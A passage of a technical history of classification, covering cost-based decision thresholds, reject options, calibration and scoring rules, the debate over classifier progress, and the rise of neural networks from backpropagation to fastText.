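Costs are easy to write down wrongly. A well-known set of German credit data comes with a cost of 5 for lending to a bad customer, 1 for refusing a good one and 0 for the two correct decisions. Elkan objects that refusing a loan leaves the bank with the same money whoever the customer is, so both kinds of refusal must have the same entry. If refusals count as 0, a good loan as a gain of 1 and a bad loan as a loss of 5, the totals change, but under both versions the bank should refuse when the probability of a bad loan reaches 1/6. scikit-learn's *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning* uses the same data to show that the default threshold of 0.5 is probably not the best choice.

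Developers often tried instead to build the costs into the training data by discarding examples of the common class. Elkan derived the proportion to keep. To make a method that uses a threshold of 0.5 act as if the threshold were 0.1, one should keep one in nine negative examples (0.1/0.9). He then argued that changing the proportion has little effect on two standard types of classifier, and recommended training on the original data and applying the costs to the probabilities afterwards. This also lets the bank revise the costs without retraining.

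### Passing a case to a person

The bank can also refer a message to a clerk. If that costs 0.5 and the clerk always gets it right, the expected costs are 1 − p for opening a request, 9p for doing nothing and 0.5 for the clerk. Opening a request is cheaper than the clerk when p is above 0.5, and doing nothing is cheaper than the clerk when p is below about 0.056. Between these two thresholds, the bank should send the message to the clerk.

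| Probability of a refund request | Open a request | Do nothing | Refer to a clerk | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 0.38 | 5.58 | 0.50 | open |
| 0.43 | 0.57 | 3.87 | 0.50 | refer |
| 0.18 | 0.82 | 1.62 | 0.50 | refer |
| 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.27 | 0.50 | do nothing |

The old threshold of 0.1 now lies within the range of scores referred to the clerk. At that threshold, both automatic actions have an expected cost of 0.9, so a clerk who costs more than 0.9 per message is never worth using. Clerks also make mistakes, and the cost of a referral should include the expected cost of those mistakes.

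Chow's 1970 paper, written at IBM, analyzed the benefit of rejecting cases when all errors are equally bad. The rule is to reject whenever the probability of the top class is below 1 − t, where t is the cost of a rejection divided by the cost of an error. Chow called t the rejection threshold. It is also the rate at which further rejections prevent errors. With t at 0.1, rejecting ten cases whose top-class probability is just under 0.9 prevents about one error.

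As errors become rarer, avoiding each additional one requires rejecting more cases. One of Chow's examples has two equally common classes whose measurements follow bell curves of the same width. If the averages are two standard deviations apart, the best classifier without a reject option is wrong 15.9% of the time. Chow's formulas give an error rate of 4.5% if it rejects 33% of cases, and 1.8% if it rejects 52%. It would have classified most of the rejected cases correctly.

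*Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* credits the cost-based model to Chow's 1970 article, but the 1957 design already assigned a cost to rejection.

Chow also showed how to calculate the error rate from the probabilities without labelled data, provided that the probabilities are right. If a machine accepts 1,000 characters and the average probability of its chosen answers is 0.98, about 20 of those answers should be wrong.

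### When the probabilities are wrong

The reasoning in this section has relied on that condition since the cost threshold was introduced. A cost-based rule uses the predicted probabilities themselves, and precision and recall don't measure whether those are accurate.

If a classifier gives each of 1,000 messages a 0.05 probability of being a refund request, but 150 of them are refund requests, the bank's software still leaves all 1,000 alone because 0.05 is below the threshold of 0.056. The 150 misses cost 1,350, whereas sending all 1,000 messages to the clerk would have cost 500.

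Some classifiers produce distorted probabilities because of how they work. Naive Bayes, the method Maron used to classify abstracts in 1961, treats words as independent. If "charged" and "twice" always occur together and each multiplies the odds of a refund request by 4, the method multiplies the odds by 16. Starting from even odds, it gives a probability of 0.94 when the correct value is 0.80. According to Elkan, naive Bayes classifiers usually give probabilities too close to 0 or 1 but tend to rank examples correctly.

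A sound classifier can also give wrong probabilities when the mix of cases changes. A developer might train a fraud detector on equal numbers of fraudulent and honest payments, so that the rare class has enough weight in training. In the card data mentioned earlier, only 0.17% of payments were fraudulent. If the detector gives a payment a fraud probability of 0.9, the odds of fraud are 9 to 1 in the balanced data. By Bayes' rule, the odds in the real data are about 9 × 0.0017, or 0.015, which is a probability of about 1.5%. Elkan proved a general formula for this correction. It assumes that fraudulent payments look the same in both sets of data, and that honest ones do too.

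*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule for the reject option no longer gives the best trade-off between misclassifications and rejections when the estimated probabilities contain errors. It proposes a separate threshold for each class and tests this method on remote-sensing images.

If a classifier's probabilities are poor, the bank can try many thresholds on labelled data and keep the one with the lowest total cost. Elkan recommends something like this for naive Bayes. The bank then needs labelled messages for every question it asks, and must search again whenever a cost changes. With a calibrated classifier, it can calculate the threshold from the costs alone.

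### Scoring rules

Accuracy can't distinguish a probability forecast of 0.51 from one of 0.99. Measuring the distance between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that didn't, does distinguish them but rewards exaggeration. If the true probability of rain is 0.7, a forecast of 0.7 has an expected distance of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, while a forecast of 1 has an expected distance of only 0.30.

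Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed a better measure in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). For a yes-or-no event, the usual form of the Brier score is the squared distance, (r − y)², where r is the forecast and y the outcome. If the true probability is q, the expected loss is

$$q(1-r)^2 + (1-q)r^2 = q(1-q) + (r-q)^2$$

The forecaster cannot change q(1 − q), and (r − q)² is zero only if r equals q, so the expected loss is lowest when r equals q. With q at 0.7, the expected loss is 0.21 for reporting 0.7, 0.25 for reporting 0.5 and 0.30 for reporting 1. A rule like this, which gives the best expected score for reporting one's true probability, is a *proper scoring rule*.

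The statistician I. J. Good suggested another scoring rule in *Rational Decisions* (1952) to encourage people to estimate probabilities accurately. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. When the true probability q is 0.7, the expected loss is 0.61 for reporting 0.7 and 0.76 for reporting 0.9. It is infinite for reporting 1, because the forecaster has given probability 0 to an outcome that occurs 30% of the time. The logarithmic rule penalizes false certainty much more severely than Brier's, under which the loss on a single event is at most 1.

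Summed over all the examples, Good's loss is the negative logarithm of the likelihood that logistic regression maximises. Developers have recently also begun to use scoring rules as the reward when training language models.

Finley's tornado forecasts of 1884 show what the Brier score measures. Finley gave no probabilities, so his forecasts count as probabilities of 1 or 0. The table compares them with two alternatives based on the frequencies in his results.

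| Forecast | Average Brier loss |
|---|---|
| Finley's, read as 1 or 0 | 0.034 |
| 1.8% every time | 0.018 |
| 28% when Finley forecast a tornado, 0.9% when he didn't | 0.015 |

Finley did worse than someone who always stated the average frequency. His forecasts still contained information, since the best row depends on them. His mistake was to state them as certainties. The two alternatives benefit from hindsight, because their percentages come from the outcomes they are graded on.

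The middle row is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding when to take shelter. A good classifier must therefore be calibrated and also give different probabilities to different cases, and the Brier score rewards both.

### Measuring and repairing calibration

People who want to measure calibration by itself mostly use the *expected calibration error*. They sort the predictions into bins by the probability of the top class, which they call the classifier's confidence, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers:

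$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b and N is the total. For 100 predictions in three bins, the calculation might look like this:

| Predictions | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.95 | 45 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| 30 | 0.75 | 18 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.045 |
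| 20 | 0.55 | 11 | 0.55 | 0 | 0 |

The total is 0.07, so confidence and accuracy differ by seven percentage points on average. The result depends on the number of bins, and errors in opposite directions within a bin cancel out. For a yes-or-no question, a bin around 0.9 contains both confident yeses and confident noes. If the yeses are right less often than stated and the noes more often, the bin can look perfectly calibrated. A bank with a threshold of 0.1 should check the cases near 0.1 separately.

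Miscalibration is often easy to repair if some labelled data is available. John Platt of Microsoft Research found a method in 1999 for support vector machines, a type of classifier whose scores are not probabilities. *Platt scaling* passes the score s through a sigmoid with two adjustable numbers:

$$p = \sigma(a s + b)$$

Platt scaling is a logistic regression with a single feature, the original classifier's score. The developer fits its slope a and intercept b on examples that the classifier did not train on, because its scores on the training examples tend to be too extreme. Fitting only two numbers doesn't take many labels. As long as a is positive, the order of the cases stays the same.

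*Temperature scaling* calibrates a classifier with many classes by dividing every score by one adjustable number, T, before softmax. Scores of 4, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. With T = 2, the scores become 2, 0.5 and 0, and the probabilities become 0.74, 0.16 and 0.10. The top class stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. The developer picks the T that gives the best logarithmic score on held-out labelled data. Since the same T applies to every input, the method can't correct a classifier that is overconfident about some kinds of message and underconfident about others.

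### Overconfident networks

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) popularized temperature scaling in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. They compared a small image classifier of a 1990s design with a 110-layer network on photographs in 100 classes. The small network's confidence roughly matched its accuracy. The deep network was much more accurate but far too confident. Temperature scaling reduced the deep network's expected calibration error from about 16.5% to about 1.3%.

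Their explanation starts from the logarithmic score used to train the network. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still improve that score by raising its probabilities towards 1. It keeps making mistakes on new examples, but now with higher confidence. A proper scoring rule favours the true probabilities only in expectation over the real mix of cases, so once a network has memorised its training set, further training on it no longer corrects overconfidence.

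That finding was about the networks of its time. Minderer and colleagues (2021) found in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that some newer and more accurate image classifiers were among the best calibrated, so overconfidence doesn't simply grow with size or accuracy.

A language model's calibration depends heavily on its stage of training. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared the model's confidence on multiple-choice questions with its accuracy. The two matched closely after pretraining, which teaches a model to predict the next word, but much less closely after the further training that turned it into an assistant.

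Language models can also state their confidence in words, which must be calibrated separately. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) asked models to answer very difficult questions and give a confidence between 0% and 100% for each answer. The models of early 2025 got few answers right but usually stated high confidence, and their calibration errors were above 70%. The test exaggerates the problem to some extent because it includes only questions that earlier models got wrong. Its calibration measure also squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy before averaging them, so the result is not directly comparable with the 16.5% for images.

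Overconfidence may come partly from the reward used in training. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani et al., 2025) found that training a model on whether its answers were right or wrong made it overconfident, and that adding a Brier score to the reward greatly reduced calibration error without loss of accuracy.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, make a similar argument about tests. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or for "I don't know", so guessing never scores worse than abstaining. They propose that each question state a confidence target t, and that a wrong answer lose t/(1 − t) points. With a target of 0.9, the penalty is 9 points. A model that is right with probability p can then expect p − 9(1 − p) points from answering, which is more than zero only if p is above 0.9.

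## From hand-made features to learned ones, 1967 to 2017

Thresholds and calibration can't make up for missing features, such as the word "don't", which the two-word refund model doesn't include. Until about 2012, most people dealt with this by measuring more things by hand and inventing classifiers that used the measurements better. Neural networks that learn their own features had existed since the 1980s, but they became the standard method for images only after 2012, and for text later.

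### Neighbours, trees and margins

A *nearest neighbour* classifier needs no training. It stores the labelled examples, finds the one whose features are closest to those of a new case, and copies its label. Wilson (1972) traces the idea to Fix and Hodges in 1952. Cover and Hart (1967), in *Nearest neighbor pattern classification*, proved that, with enough examples, the method is wrong at most twice as often as the best possible classifier. To see why, suppose that 90% of the messages with certain features are refund requests. The best classifier always answers "refund request" and is wrong 10% of the time. With a huge number of examples, the neighbour has practically the same features as the new message, so the method is wrong when exactly one of the two is a refund request, which has probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%. With fewer examples, the results depend heavily on the measure of distance.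 If petals are in millimetres and sepals in centimetres, for example, the petal measurements almost entirely determine which example is nearest.

A *decision tree* sorts cases by a series of tests on one feature at a time. The learning program tries every feature and every cut-off, keeps the cut that leaves the two groups least mixed, and repeats the search inside each group. *Classification and Regression Trees*, a 1984 book by Leo Breiman, Jerome Friedman and two colleagues, measures mixing by the Gini impurity, one minus the sum of the squared class shares. Fisher's irises start at 0.667, because each species makes up a third of the flowers. A cut at a petal length of 2.45 cm puts all fifty setosas in their own group, and the average impurity falls to 0.333. With a second cut, at a petal width of 1.75 cm, to separate the other two species, the tree classifies 144 of the 150 flowers correctly,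 slightly fewer than Fisher's method. A small tree is easy to check by eye, but changing a few training examples can change the top cut and everything below it.

*Support vector machines* go back to the margin, the distance between the boundary and the closest example. A perceptron stops at whatever boundary first separates the classes, even if it almost touches some of the examples. A support vector machine uses the boundary with the widest margin. With labels s of +1 or −1, the computer looks for the smallest weights that satisfy

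$$s\,(w \cdot x + b) \ge 1 \quad \text{for every example}$$

The closest examples lie at a distance of 1/‖w‖ from the boundary, so the smallest weights give the widest margin. Only these examples, called support vectors, determine the boundary, so deleting any of the others doesn't move it. Cortes and Vapnik (1995), in *Support-Vector Networks*, extended the method to classes that overlap. Their "soft margin" lets some examples fall on the wrong side, and the developer sets the penalty for each violation.

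The boundary is still a straight line or a flat plane. Boser, Guyon and Vapnik (1992), in *A Training Algorithm for Optimal Margin Classifiers*, extended the same method to curved boundaries. The classifier's score depends on the examples only through dot products u·v, so the dot product can be replaced with another function, called a kernel. For examples with two inputs, the kernel (u·v + 1)² equals the dot product of two longer lists, each with six features: 1, √2x₁, √2x₂, x₁², x₂² and √2x₁x₂. For u = (1,1) and v = (1,0), both calculations give 4. The product x₁x₂ in that list is the extra feature needed for XOR. Cortes and Vapnik note that a polynomial of degree four or five on 200 inputs can involve a billion features, and the kernel avoids computing them. A person still chooses the kernel before training starts.

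*Boosting* combines many weak classifiers, often trees with a single test. AdaBoost, which Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire published in the mid-1990s, trains them one after another and gives more weight to the examples that the last one got wrong. Suppose ten examples start with a weight of 0.1 each and the best single test misclassifies three. The test's error ε is 0.3, and its vote in the final decision is ½ ln((1 − ε)/ε), or 0.42. A test with an error of 0.1 would get a vote of 1.10, and one that did no better than a coin toss would get 0. AdaBoost then raises the weight of each misclassified example to 0.167 and lowers the other seven to 0.071. The three mistakes now make up half of the total weight, so a next test that made the same mistakes would do no better than chance. The finished classifier adds up the votes, so it is again a weighted sum, with small trees as its features.

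Breiman's *random forests* (2001) also combine trees, but train them independently. Each tree learns from a random sample of the training examples, drawn with replacement, and at each cut the program considers only a few randomly chosen features. The forest's answer is the majority vote. If three trees are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 89.6% of the time, but if all three make the same mistakes, the majority is no more accurate than one tree. The random choices make the trees less alike, and voting reduces the instability of single trees.

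### Counting words

All these methods need a fixed-length list of numbers, but texts vary in length. The usual solution was the *bag-of-words* representation, a list that records how often each vocabulary word occurs in the text, with one position per word. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, any text becomes a list of 50,000 numbers, nearly all of them zero (Raschka, 2026, *Language Models for Text Classification*). Maron had picked 90 clue words by hand in 1961, but with a bag of words the vocabulary can be every word in the training set, and the learning algorithm determines which ones matter.

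Spam filtering suited the method well, because single words are strong evidence of spam. Sahami, Dumais and colleagues (1998), in *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail*, used naive Bayes, the same kind of calculation as Maron's. Their filter moved a message to the junk folder only if its probability of being junk was at least 99.9%. By the cost rule, that threshold treats losing a real message as 999 times as bad as letting a spam message through. With words alone, the filter caught about 94% of the junk in a small test. Adding hand-made features, such as the phrase "be over 21" and whether the sender had a university address, raised the share to about 98%.

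Counting the words in a text discards their order. Raschka points out that "the dog bites the man" and "the man bites the dog" give identical word counts, so no classifier that uses only those counts can tell them apart. Nor could it distinguish a bank customer who writes "I want a refund, not a replacement" from one who writes "I want a replacement, not a refund."

Developers can recover some of the word order by counting pairs or longer runs of words, called *n-grams*. Pairs barely help here, since the two messages share five of their six pairs. The run "not a refund" distinguishes them, but a 50,000-word vocabulary allows 125 trillion three-word runs. Even the list of runs that occur in the training data is long, and most occur too rarely for the classifier to learn a useful weight. Raschka still tries a bag of words with logistic regression first on every text classification problem,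 because it is easy to build and takes little compute.

### How much had classifiers improved?

By the early 2000s, papers on new classifiers routinely reported that they beat the old ones. David Hand, a statistician at Imperial College London who had worked on consumer credit for years, thought that much of this progress was an illusion. Hand (2006), in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, took ten data sets at random from a collection of published comparisons and looked up the lowest error rate that anybody had reported on each. He compared it with the error rates of Fisher's linear discriminant and of always guessing the most common class. Four of the ten show the range:

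| Data set | Always guess the most common class | Linear discriminant | Best published result | Share of the possible gain that the linear method achieves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image segmentation | 76.0% | 8.3% | 1.4% | 91% |
| Satellite images | 75.8% | 16.0% | 8.5% | 89% |
| Diabetes | 35.0% | 22.1% | 19.8% | 85% |
| Heart disease | 56.0% | 14.1% | 14.1% | 100% |

The last column gives the linear method's improvement over guessing as a percentage of the best method's improvement. It was at least 85% on all ten data sets. The best error rate on the simulated waveforms is listed as 0.35%, which must be a mistake, since the problem's designers calculated that no classifier can get below about 14%. Leaving out that data set doesn't change the pattern.

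Jerome Friedman, who co-wrote the 1984 book on trees and invented a widely used form of boosting, drew the opposite conclusion from the same numbers. In *Comment* (2006), he compared the error rates with each other instead of with guessing. The linear method made at least 45% more mistakes than the best method on more than half of the data sets, and nearly six times as many on image segmentation. A post office whose zip code reader makes twice as many errors pays twice as much to deal with misdirected mail. Friedman had never come across a problem in which the costs were proportional to the share in Hand's last column.

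Friedman also objected to judging classifiers by error rate. A classifier can reach the lowest error rate by giving the right class the highest probability, even if the probabilities themselves are far off. A more flexible method may therefore estimate probabilities much better while its error rate hardly changes. The better estimates would help a bank that sets its thresholds by cost.

Hand also argued that a more complex model's advantage can fade before the model is put to use. He had data on 92,258 people who took out two-year loans from a large British bank between 1993 and 1997. He trained a linear discriminant and a decision tree on some of the earliest customers and applied both to later ones, in order. The tree was better at first, but its advantage had faded by around the 40,000th customer. It takes two years to find out who has repaid a two-year loan, and by then the bank had reached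 roughly that customer. A bank that built the tree from complete records could therefore have started using it only when it was no longer much better than the linear discriminant. Hand explained that the simple model captures the large, lasting differences between good and bad borrowers, while the tree also picks up smaller ones that don't last.

Practitioners reported similar problems. Stine (2006), in *Comment*, describes helping a company predict which job applicants would succeed, with disappointing results. It took two years to learn how the people in the training data had done, and by then the economy and the applicants had changed. The company had also rearranged its application form to emphasise the questions that were important in the model, so the answers probably no longer measured the same things. Gayler (2006), in *Comment*, who worked in credit scoring, reports that the oldest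 data behind a scoring model is often three years old when the lender starts using the model, and that the lender may then use it for another three. Lenders also have to justify each feature legally, which is easier if the feature predicts default by itself than if it matters only in combination with others.

Weights often don't matter much either. Suppose four features are on the same scale and every pair has a correlation of 0.8. Then any weighted sum with positive weights has a correlation of at least 0.85 with the plain average of the four, so tuning the weights can't change the ranking of customers much. Gayler welcomes this because it leaves credit scorers free to choose among many nearly equal models for other reasons, such as stability.

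Simple models are not always enough, though. Robert Holte showed in 1993 that a decision tree with a single test is often nearly as accurate as a full-sized one. *Elaboration on Two Points Raised* (Holte, 2006) gives results for trees with one and two levels on fifteen data sets. On a set of chess endgames, guessing was 52% accurate, a one-level tree 66%, and a two-level tree 87%. The second level added more accuracy than the first on four of the fifteen data sets.

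In his *Rejoinder* (2006), Hand agreed that methods such as boosting and support vector machines were real advances, and said that he and Friedman were calling the same glass half empty and half full. He suspected that their different fields partly explained the disagreement. Friedman had scientific and engineering problems in mind, while Hand was thinking of credit scoring and fraud detection, where people change their behaviour. This seems right, because the shapes of handwritten digits change very slowly, so halving the error rate on them is a lasting gain, while the same gain on loan applicants may disappear before anyone can use it.

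Eight years later, Fernández-Delgado, Cernadas and colleagues (2014) published a much larger comparison, *Do we Need Hundreds of Classifiers to Solve Real World Classification Problems?* They ran 179 classifiers from 17 families on 121 data sets, nearly all from a public repository at the University of California, Irvine. The best random forest had an average accuracy of 82.3%, the best support vector machine 81.8%, a plain linear discriminant 77.0% and guessing the most common class 49.2%. The linear method achieved 84% of the forest's gain over guessing (Hand's measure) but made 30% more mistakes than the forest (Friedman's measure). Even the top-ranked random forest was the most accurate classifier on only 12 of the 121 data sets.

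The study concluded that random forests were clearly the best family of classifiers. *Are Random Forests Truly the Best Classifiers?* (Wainberg, Alipanahi and Frey, 2016) found serious flaws in the evidence for that claim. The original researchers had tuned many of the classifiers on examples that they later used for testing, which tends to inflate the scores. They had also left failed runs out of the averages, so each classifier was averaged over slightly different data sets. On the data sets that all eight leading classifiers could handle, a neural network and the best random forest both scored 81.8% and the best support vector machine scored 81.3%, and the differences were not statistically significant. The three random forests among the top five were the same program with different settings.

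Several very different methods nearly tied, about five points ahead of a linear method from the 1930s. This is partly because, in nearly all the data sets, someone had already reduced the flowers, patients or images to a short list of useful measurements. Fernández-Delgado and colleagues had also excluded 25 data sets as too large for their software. Learned features turned out to make the biggest difference on large collections of raw images and text.

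### XOR with two hidden units

No weighted sum of two inputs can compute XOR, but a network with a *hidden layer*, a layer of units between the inputs and the output, can. Take two hidden units that each compute a weighted sum and output 1 if it is above 0 and 0 otherwise:

$$
\begin{aligned}
h_1 &= 1 \ \text{ if } \ x_1 + x_2 - 0.5 > 0\\
h_2 &= 1 \ \text{ if } \ x_1 + x_2 - 1.5 > 0
\end{aligned}
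$$

The unit h₁ is 1 if at least one input is 1, and h₂ is 1 only if both are. The output unit then applies a weighted sum to the hidden units instead of the inputs:

| Inputs | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ − h₂ − 0.5 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| (1,0) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| (0,1) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| (1,1) | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |

The hidden layer maps (1,0) and (0,1) to the same point, so one straight line can then separate the classes. The output unit is a linear classifier with h₁ and h₂ as its features.

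A person worked out these weights. The perceptron rule couldn't have found them, because the labels give the right answer for the output unit but not for h₁. Cortes and Vapnik recall that nobody in Rosenblatt's time knew how to adjust all the weights of such a network, so he trained only those of the last layer.

### Backpropagation on one weight

*Backpropagation* calculates how a small change in any weight in the network would change the loss. This requires units whose output changes gradually. A threshold unit jumps from 0 to 1, so a small change in a weight usually has no effect. Replacing each threshold with a sigmoid, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, solves this.

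Take the XOR network with the same weights and sigmoids in place of the thresholds, and give it the input (1,0), whose label y is 1. The computer first works forwards:

$$
\begin{aligned}
h_1 &= \sigma(1 + 0 - 0.5) = 0.622\\
h_2 &= \sigma(1 + 0 - 1.5) = 0.378\\
p &= \sigma(0.622 - 0.378 - 0.5) = 0.437
\end{aligned}
$$

The probability should be close to 1, so the weights need to change. Consider the weight a that connects x₁ to h₁, which is 1 at the moment. It affects the output through a chain of steps, and the computer works back along the chain from the output:

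| Step, from the output back to the weight | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the label and the probability | y − p | 0.563 |
| Effect of h₁ on the output's score | v₁, the weight of h₁ | 1 |
| Effect of h₁'s own score on h₁ | h₁(1 − h₁) | 0.235 |
| Effect of a on h₁'s score | x₁ | 1 |

The product of the four numbers is 0.132. It is positive, so raising a will raise the probability, and the update is

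$$a_{\text{new}} = a + \eta\,(y-p)\,v_1\,h_1(1-h_1)\,x_1$$

With a learning rate η of 1, a rises to 1.132, which raises the probability from 0.437 to 0.444 if nothing else changes. The rule for logistic regression has the same gap and the same input, but not the two factors between them, which account for the route through the hidden unit.

The product of the upper three numbers in the table is the same for every weight that leads into h₁, so the computer calculates it once and reuses it. In a deeper network, it repeats this layer by layer, adding up the contributions when a unit affects the output by several routes. Finding which way to change every weight then takes a few times as much work as computing one answer. Changing each weight a little and rerunning the network would instead take 60,000 runs for a network with 60,000 weights.

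Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams made back-propagation famous with their 1986 *Nature* paper, *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*. Cortes and Vapnik also credit David Parker and Yann LeCun, who had arrived at the method independently by 1985, and Paul Werbos had described it in his 1974 doctoral thesis. It solved part of the research problem Minsky and Papert had left open, because networks with several layers could now learn useful features from examples.

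But backpropagation lacks some of the perceptron's advantages. No theorem guarantees that it finds good weights, even if they exist. On XOR it typically needs hundreds of passes over the four inputs, whereas the perceptron learned AND in six. If both hidden units start with the same weights, they receive the same corrections and stay identical, so developers start from random weights. Depth also makes training harder, because the factor h(1 − h) is never more than 0.25. Unless the weights are large, a correction that passes back through ten layers of sigmoids shrinks to about a millionth of its size.

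### Digits and photographs

LeCun took backpropagation to Bell Labs, where Highleyman had failed to classify handwritten digits with linear boundaries almost thirty years before. LeCun's *convolutional* networks check for the same small pattern everywhere in an image. In LeNet-5, the best-known version, each unit in the first layer takes input from a patch of five by five pixels, so it has 25 weights and a constant. All the units that detect the same pattern share these 26 numbers. The first layer learns six patterns, so it has just 156 adjustable numbers for more than 120,000 connections. Further layers shrink the resulting maps and detect combinations of patterns, and the last ones classify the image as one of the ten digits. Backpropagation sets all of the network's weights, about 60,000 in total.

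LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998), in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*, tested many classifiers on the same data, 60,000 digits for training and 10,000 for testing:

| Classifier | Test error |
|---|---|
| Linear classifier on the pixels | 12.0% |
| Nearest neighbours on the pixels | 5.0% |
| Network with one hidden layer of 300 units | 4.7% |
| Support vector machine with a polynomial kernel | 1.1% |
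| LeNet-5 | 0.95% |

LeNet-5 far outperformed the linear classifier, but the support vector machine came very close to it without learning any features. The support vector machine also had no information about which pixels were next to each other, and the researchers remarked that it would have done just as well if the pixels of every image had been shuffled in the same way. LeNet-5 had that information because its designers had built it into the connections. Banks used the technology to read millions of cheques a day, but results like these gave most researchers no strong reason to abandon kernels and trees for networks that were slow and awkward to train.

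The ImageNet competition changed researchers' minds about learned features. Classifiers had to sort photographs into 1,000 classes, including many breeds of dog, after training on about 1.2 million labelled examples. The main measure was the *top-5 error*, the share of test images whose correct class was not among the classifier's five best guesses. In 2010 and 2011 the leading entries trained linear classifiers on hand-designed features, such as the directions of edges in small patches, and the winners had errors of 28.2% and 25.8%. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a convolutional network, now known as AlexNet, and had an error of 15.3%. The next best team, which used hand-designed features, had 26.2%.

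The 15.3% error came from averaging seven networks, two of which had first trained on a larger collection of images. A single network without the extra images had an error of 18.2%, still eight points lower than the next-best entry. Each network had eight layers and 60 million adjustable weights, a thousand times as many as LeNet-5, and took five to six days to train on two graphics cards. To avoid the shrinking corrections, the team replaced the sigmoid with a simpler function that outputs 0 for a negative score and the score itself for a positive one. Its slope for positive scores is 1, so corrections for those scores pass through without shrinking.

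AlexNet's basic design was not new, and its success owed a lot to the number of labelled images and the speed of the hardware. Its last layer is a logistic regression with 1,000 classes, a softmax over weighted sums of 4,096 features that the earlier layers compute from the pixels. Some of the patterns its first layer learned were edge detectors, much like those people had been designing by hand. By 2015 a network with 152 layers had reduced the error to 3.6%.

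### Neural networks for text

To use text in a neural network, researchers gave each word a *word vector*, a list of perhaps 300 numbers. Training adjusted these numbers so that words with similar uses ended up with similar lists. A network could then process the vectors in order.

A *recurrent* network reads a text one word at a time, updating a running state with each word. A toy version with single numbers shows that the state depends on word order. Let "dog" be 1, "bites" 2 and "man" 3, and let the new state be half the old state plus the new word. "Dog bites man" gives 1, then 2.5, then 4.25. "Man bites dog" gives 3, then 3.5, then 2.75. The final states differ, so a classifier that uses them can tell the sentences apart. The weakness of this method is that a word's influence halves with every word that follows, so after twenty words only about a millionth is left. The *long short-term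 memory* network, which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1997, has extra units that learn when to keep the state and when to overwrite it.

Convolutional networks also work on text. *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification* (Kim, 2014) used patterns that span three, four or five consecutive words. The network scores each pattern at every position in the sentence and keeps only that pattern's highest score. A pattern for "not a refund" would therefore detect the phrase wherever it occurred, and would also respond to "not any refund" if the vectors for "a" and "any" were similar enough. An n-gram count treats the two phrases as unrelated.

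Kim tested the network on about 10,000 sentences from film reviews. With word vectors that started out random, it classified 76.1% correctly, compared with 79.4% for an earlier linear method that counted words and word pairs. With vectors already trained on 100 billion words of unlabelled news text, the same network reached 81.5%. The labelled sentences were too few for the network to learn what words mean, and the news text supplied much of the missing information.

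Linear models also kept up on larger collections. Zhang, Zhao and LeCun (2015), in *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification*, built eight data sets with between 120,000 and 3.6 million training texts. They found that a linear classifier using n-gram counts remained hard to beat on data sets of up to several hundred thousand examples. Their network, which worked on individual letters, did better only with millions of examples.

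*Bag of Tricks for Efficient Text Classification* (Joulin, Grave and colleagues, 2016) introduced Facebook's program fastText. It averages the vectors of all the words and word pairs in a text and passes the average to a softmax. It has no nonlinear hidden layer, so each class's score is still a weighted sum of how often the words and pairs occur. The table compares fastText with a 29-layer network on three of the data sets that Zhang and colleagues built. The times are for one pass over the training data, on an ordinary processor for fastText and on a graphics card for the network.

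| Data set | Training texts | fastText | 29-layer network | Time, fastText | Time, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics, 4 classes | 120,000 | 92.5% | 91.3% | 1 second | 51 minutes |
| Yelp reviews, good or bad | 560,000 | 95.7% | 95.7% | 3 seconds | 1 hour 9 minutes |
| Amazon reviews, 1 to 5 stars | 3,000,000 | 60.2% | 63.0% | 9 seconds | 7 hours |

The network did better only on the largest dataset, where the task was to judge shades of opinion. Sorting news by topic depends mostly on which words occur, so a network gains little from learning their order. Word order does matter when a customer wants a replacement and not a refund, but such messages are too rare in most collections to affect average accuracy much.

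### A training run for every task

By 2017 a developer no longer had to design features for photographs, and had less reason to do it for text. Someone still had to define the classes, label the examples and choose the threshold. The networks also usually needed more labelled examples than the methods they replaced. ImageNet's organisers had paid tens of thousands of online workers to check millions of images.

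All this work produced a classifier for one fixed set of classes. LeNet-5 has ten outputs, one for each digit, and can't recognise letters. If a bank whose classifier has 77 classes wants to add "card swallowed by a cash machine", somebody has to find and label messages of that kind, and check whether older messages under "lost card" now belong in the new class. The developer then has to retrain the classifier, test it on fresh examples and recalibrate its probabilities. fastText cut the training to seconds but didn't shorten the labelling. A bank that wanted to ask a question just once, about a few hundred messages, would have had to label most of them to build the classifier, and those labels would nearly have answered the question already.

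## Pretrained models and classes named in words, 2008 to 2026

Kim's film review classifier did better when it started from word vectors trained on unlabelled news. In 2018 researchers began to pretrain whole networks on unlabelled text, and new tasks then needed far fewer labels. Another line of research, begun in 2008, made the names of the classes part of the input, so that a trained classifier could take on new classes with no labelled examples.

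### Pretraining and the classification head

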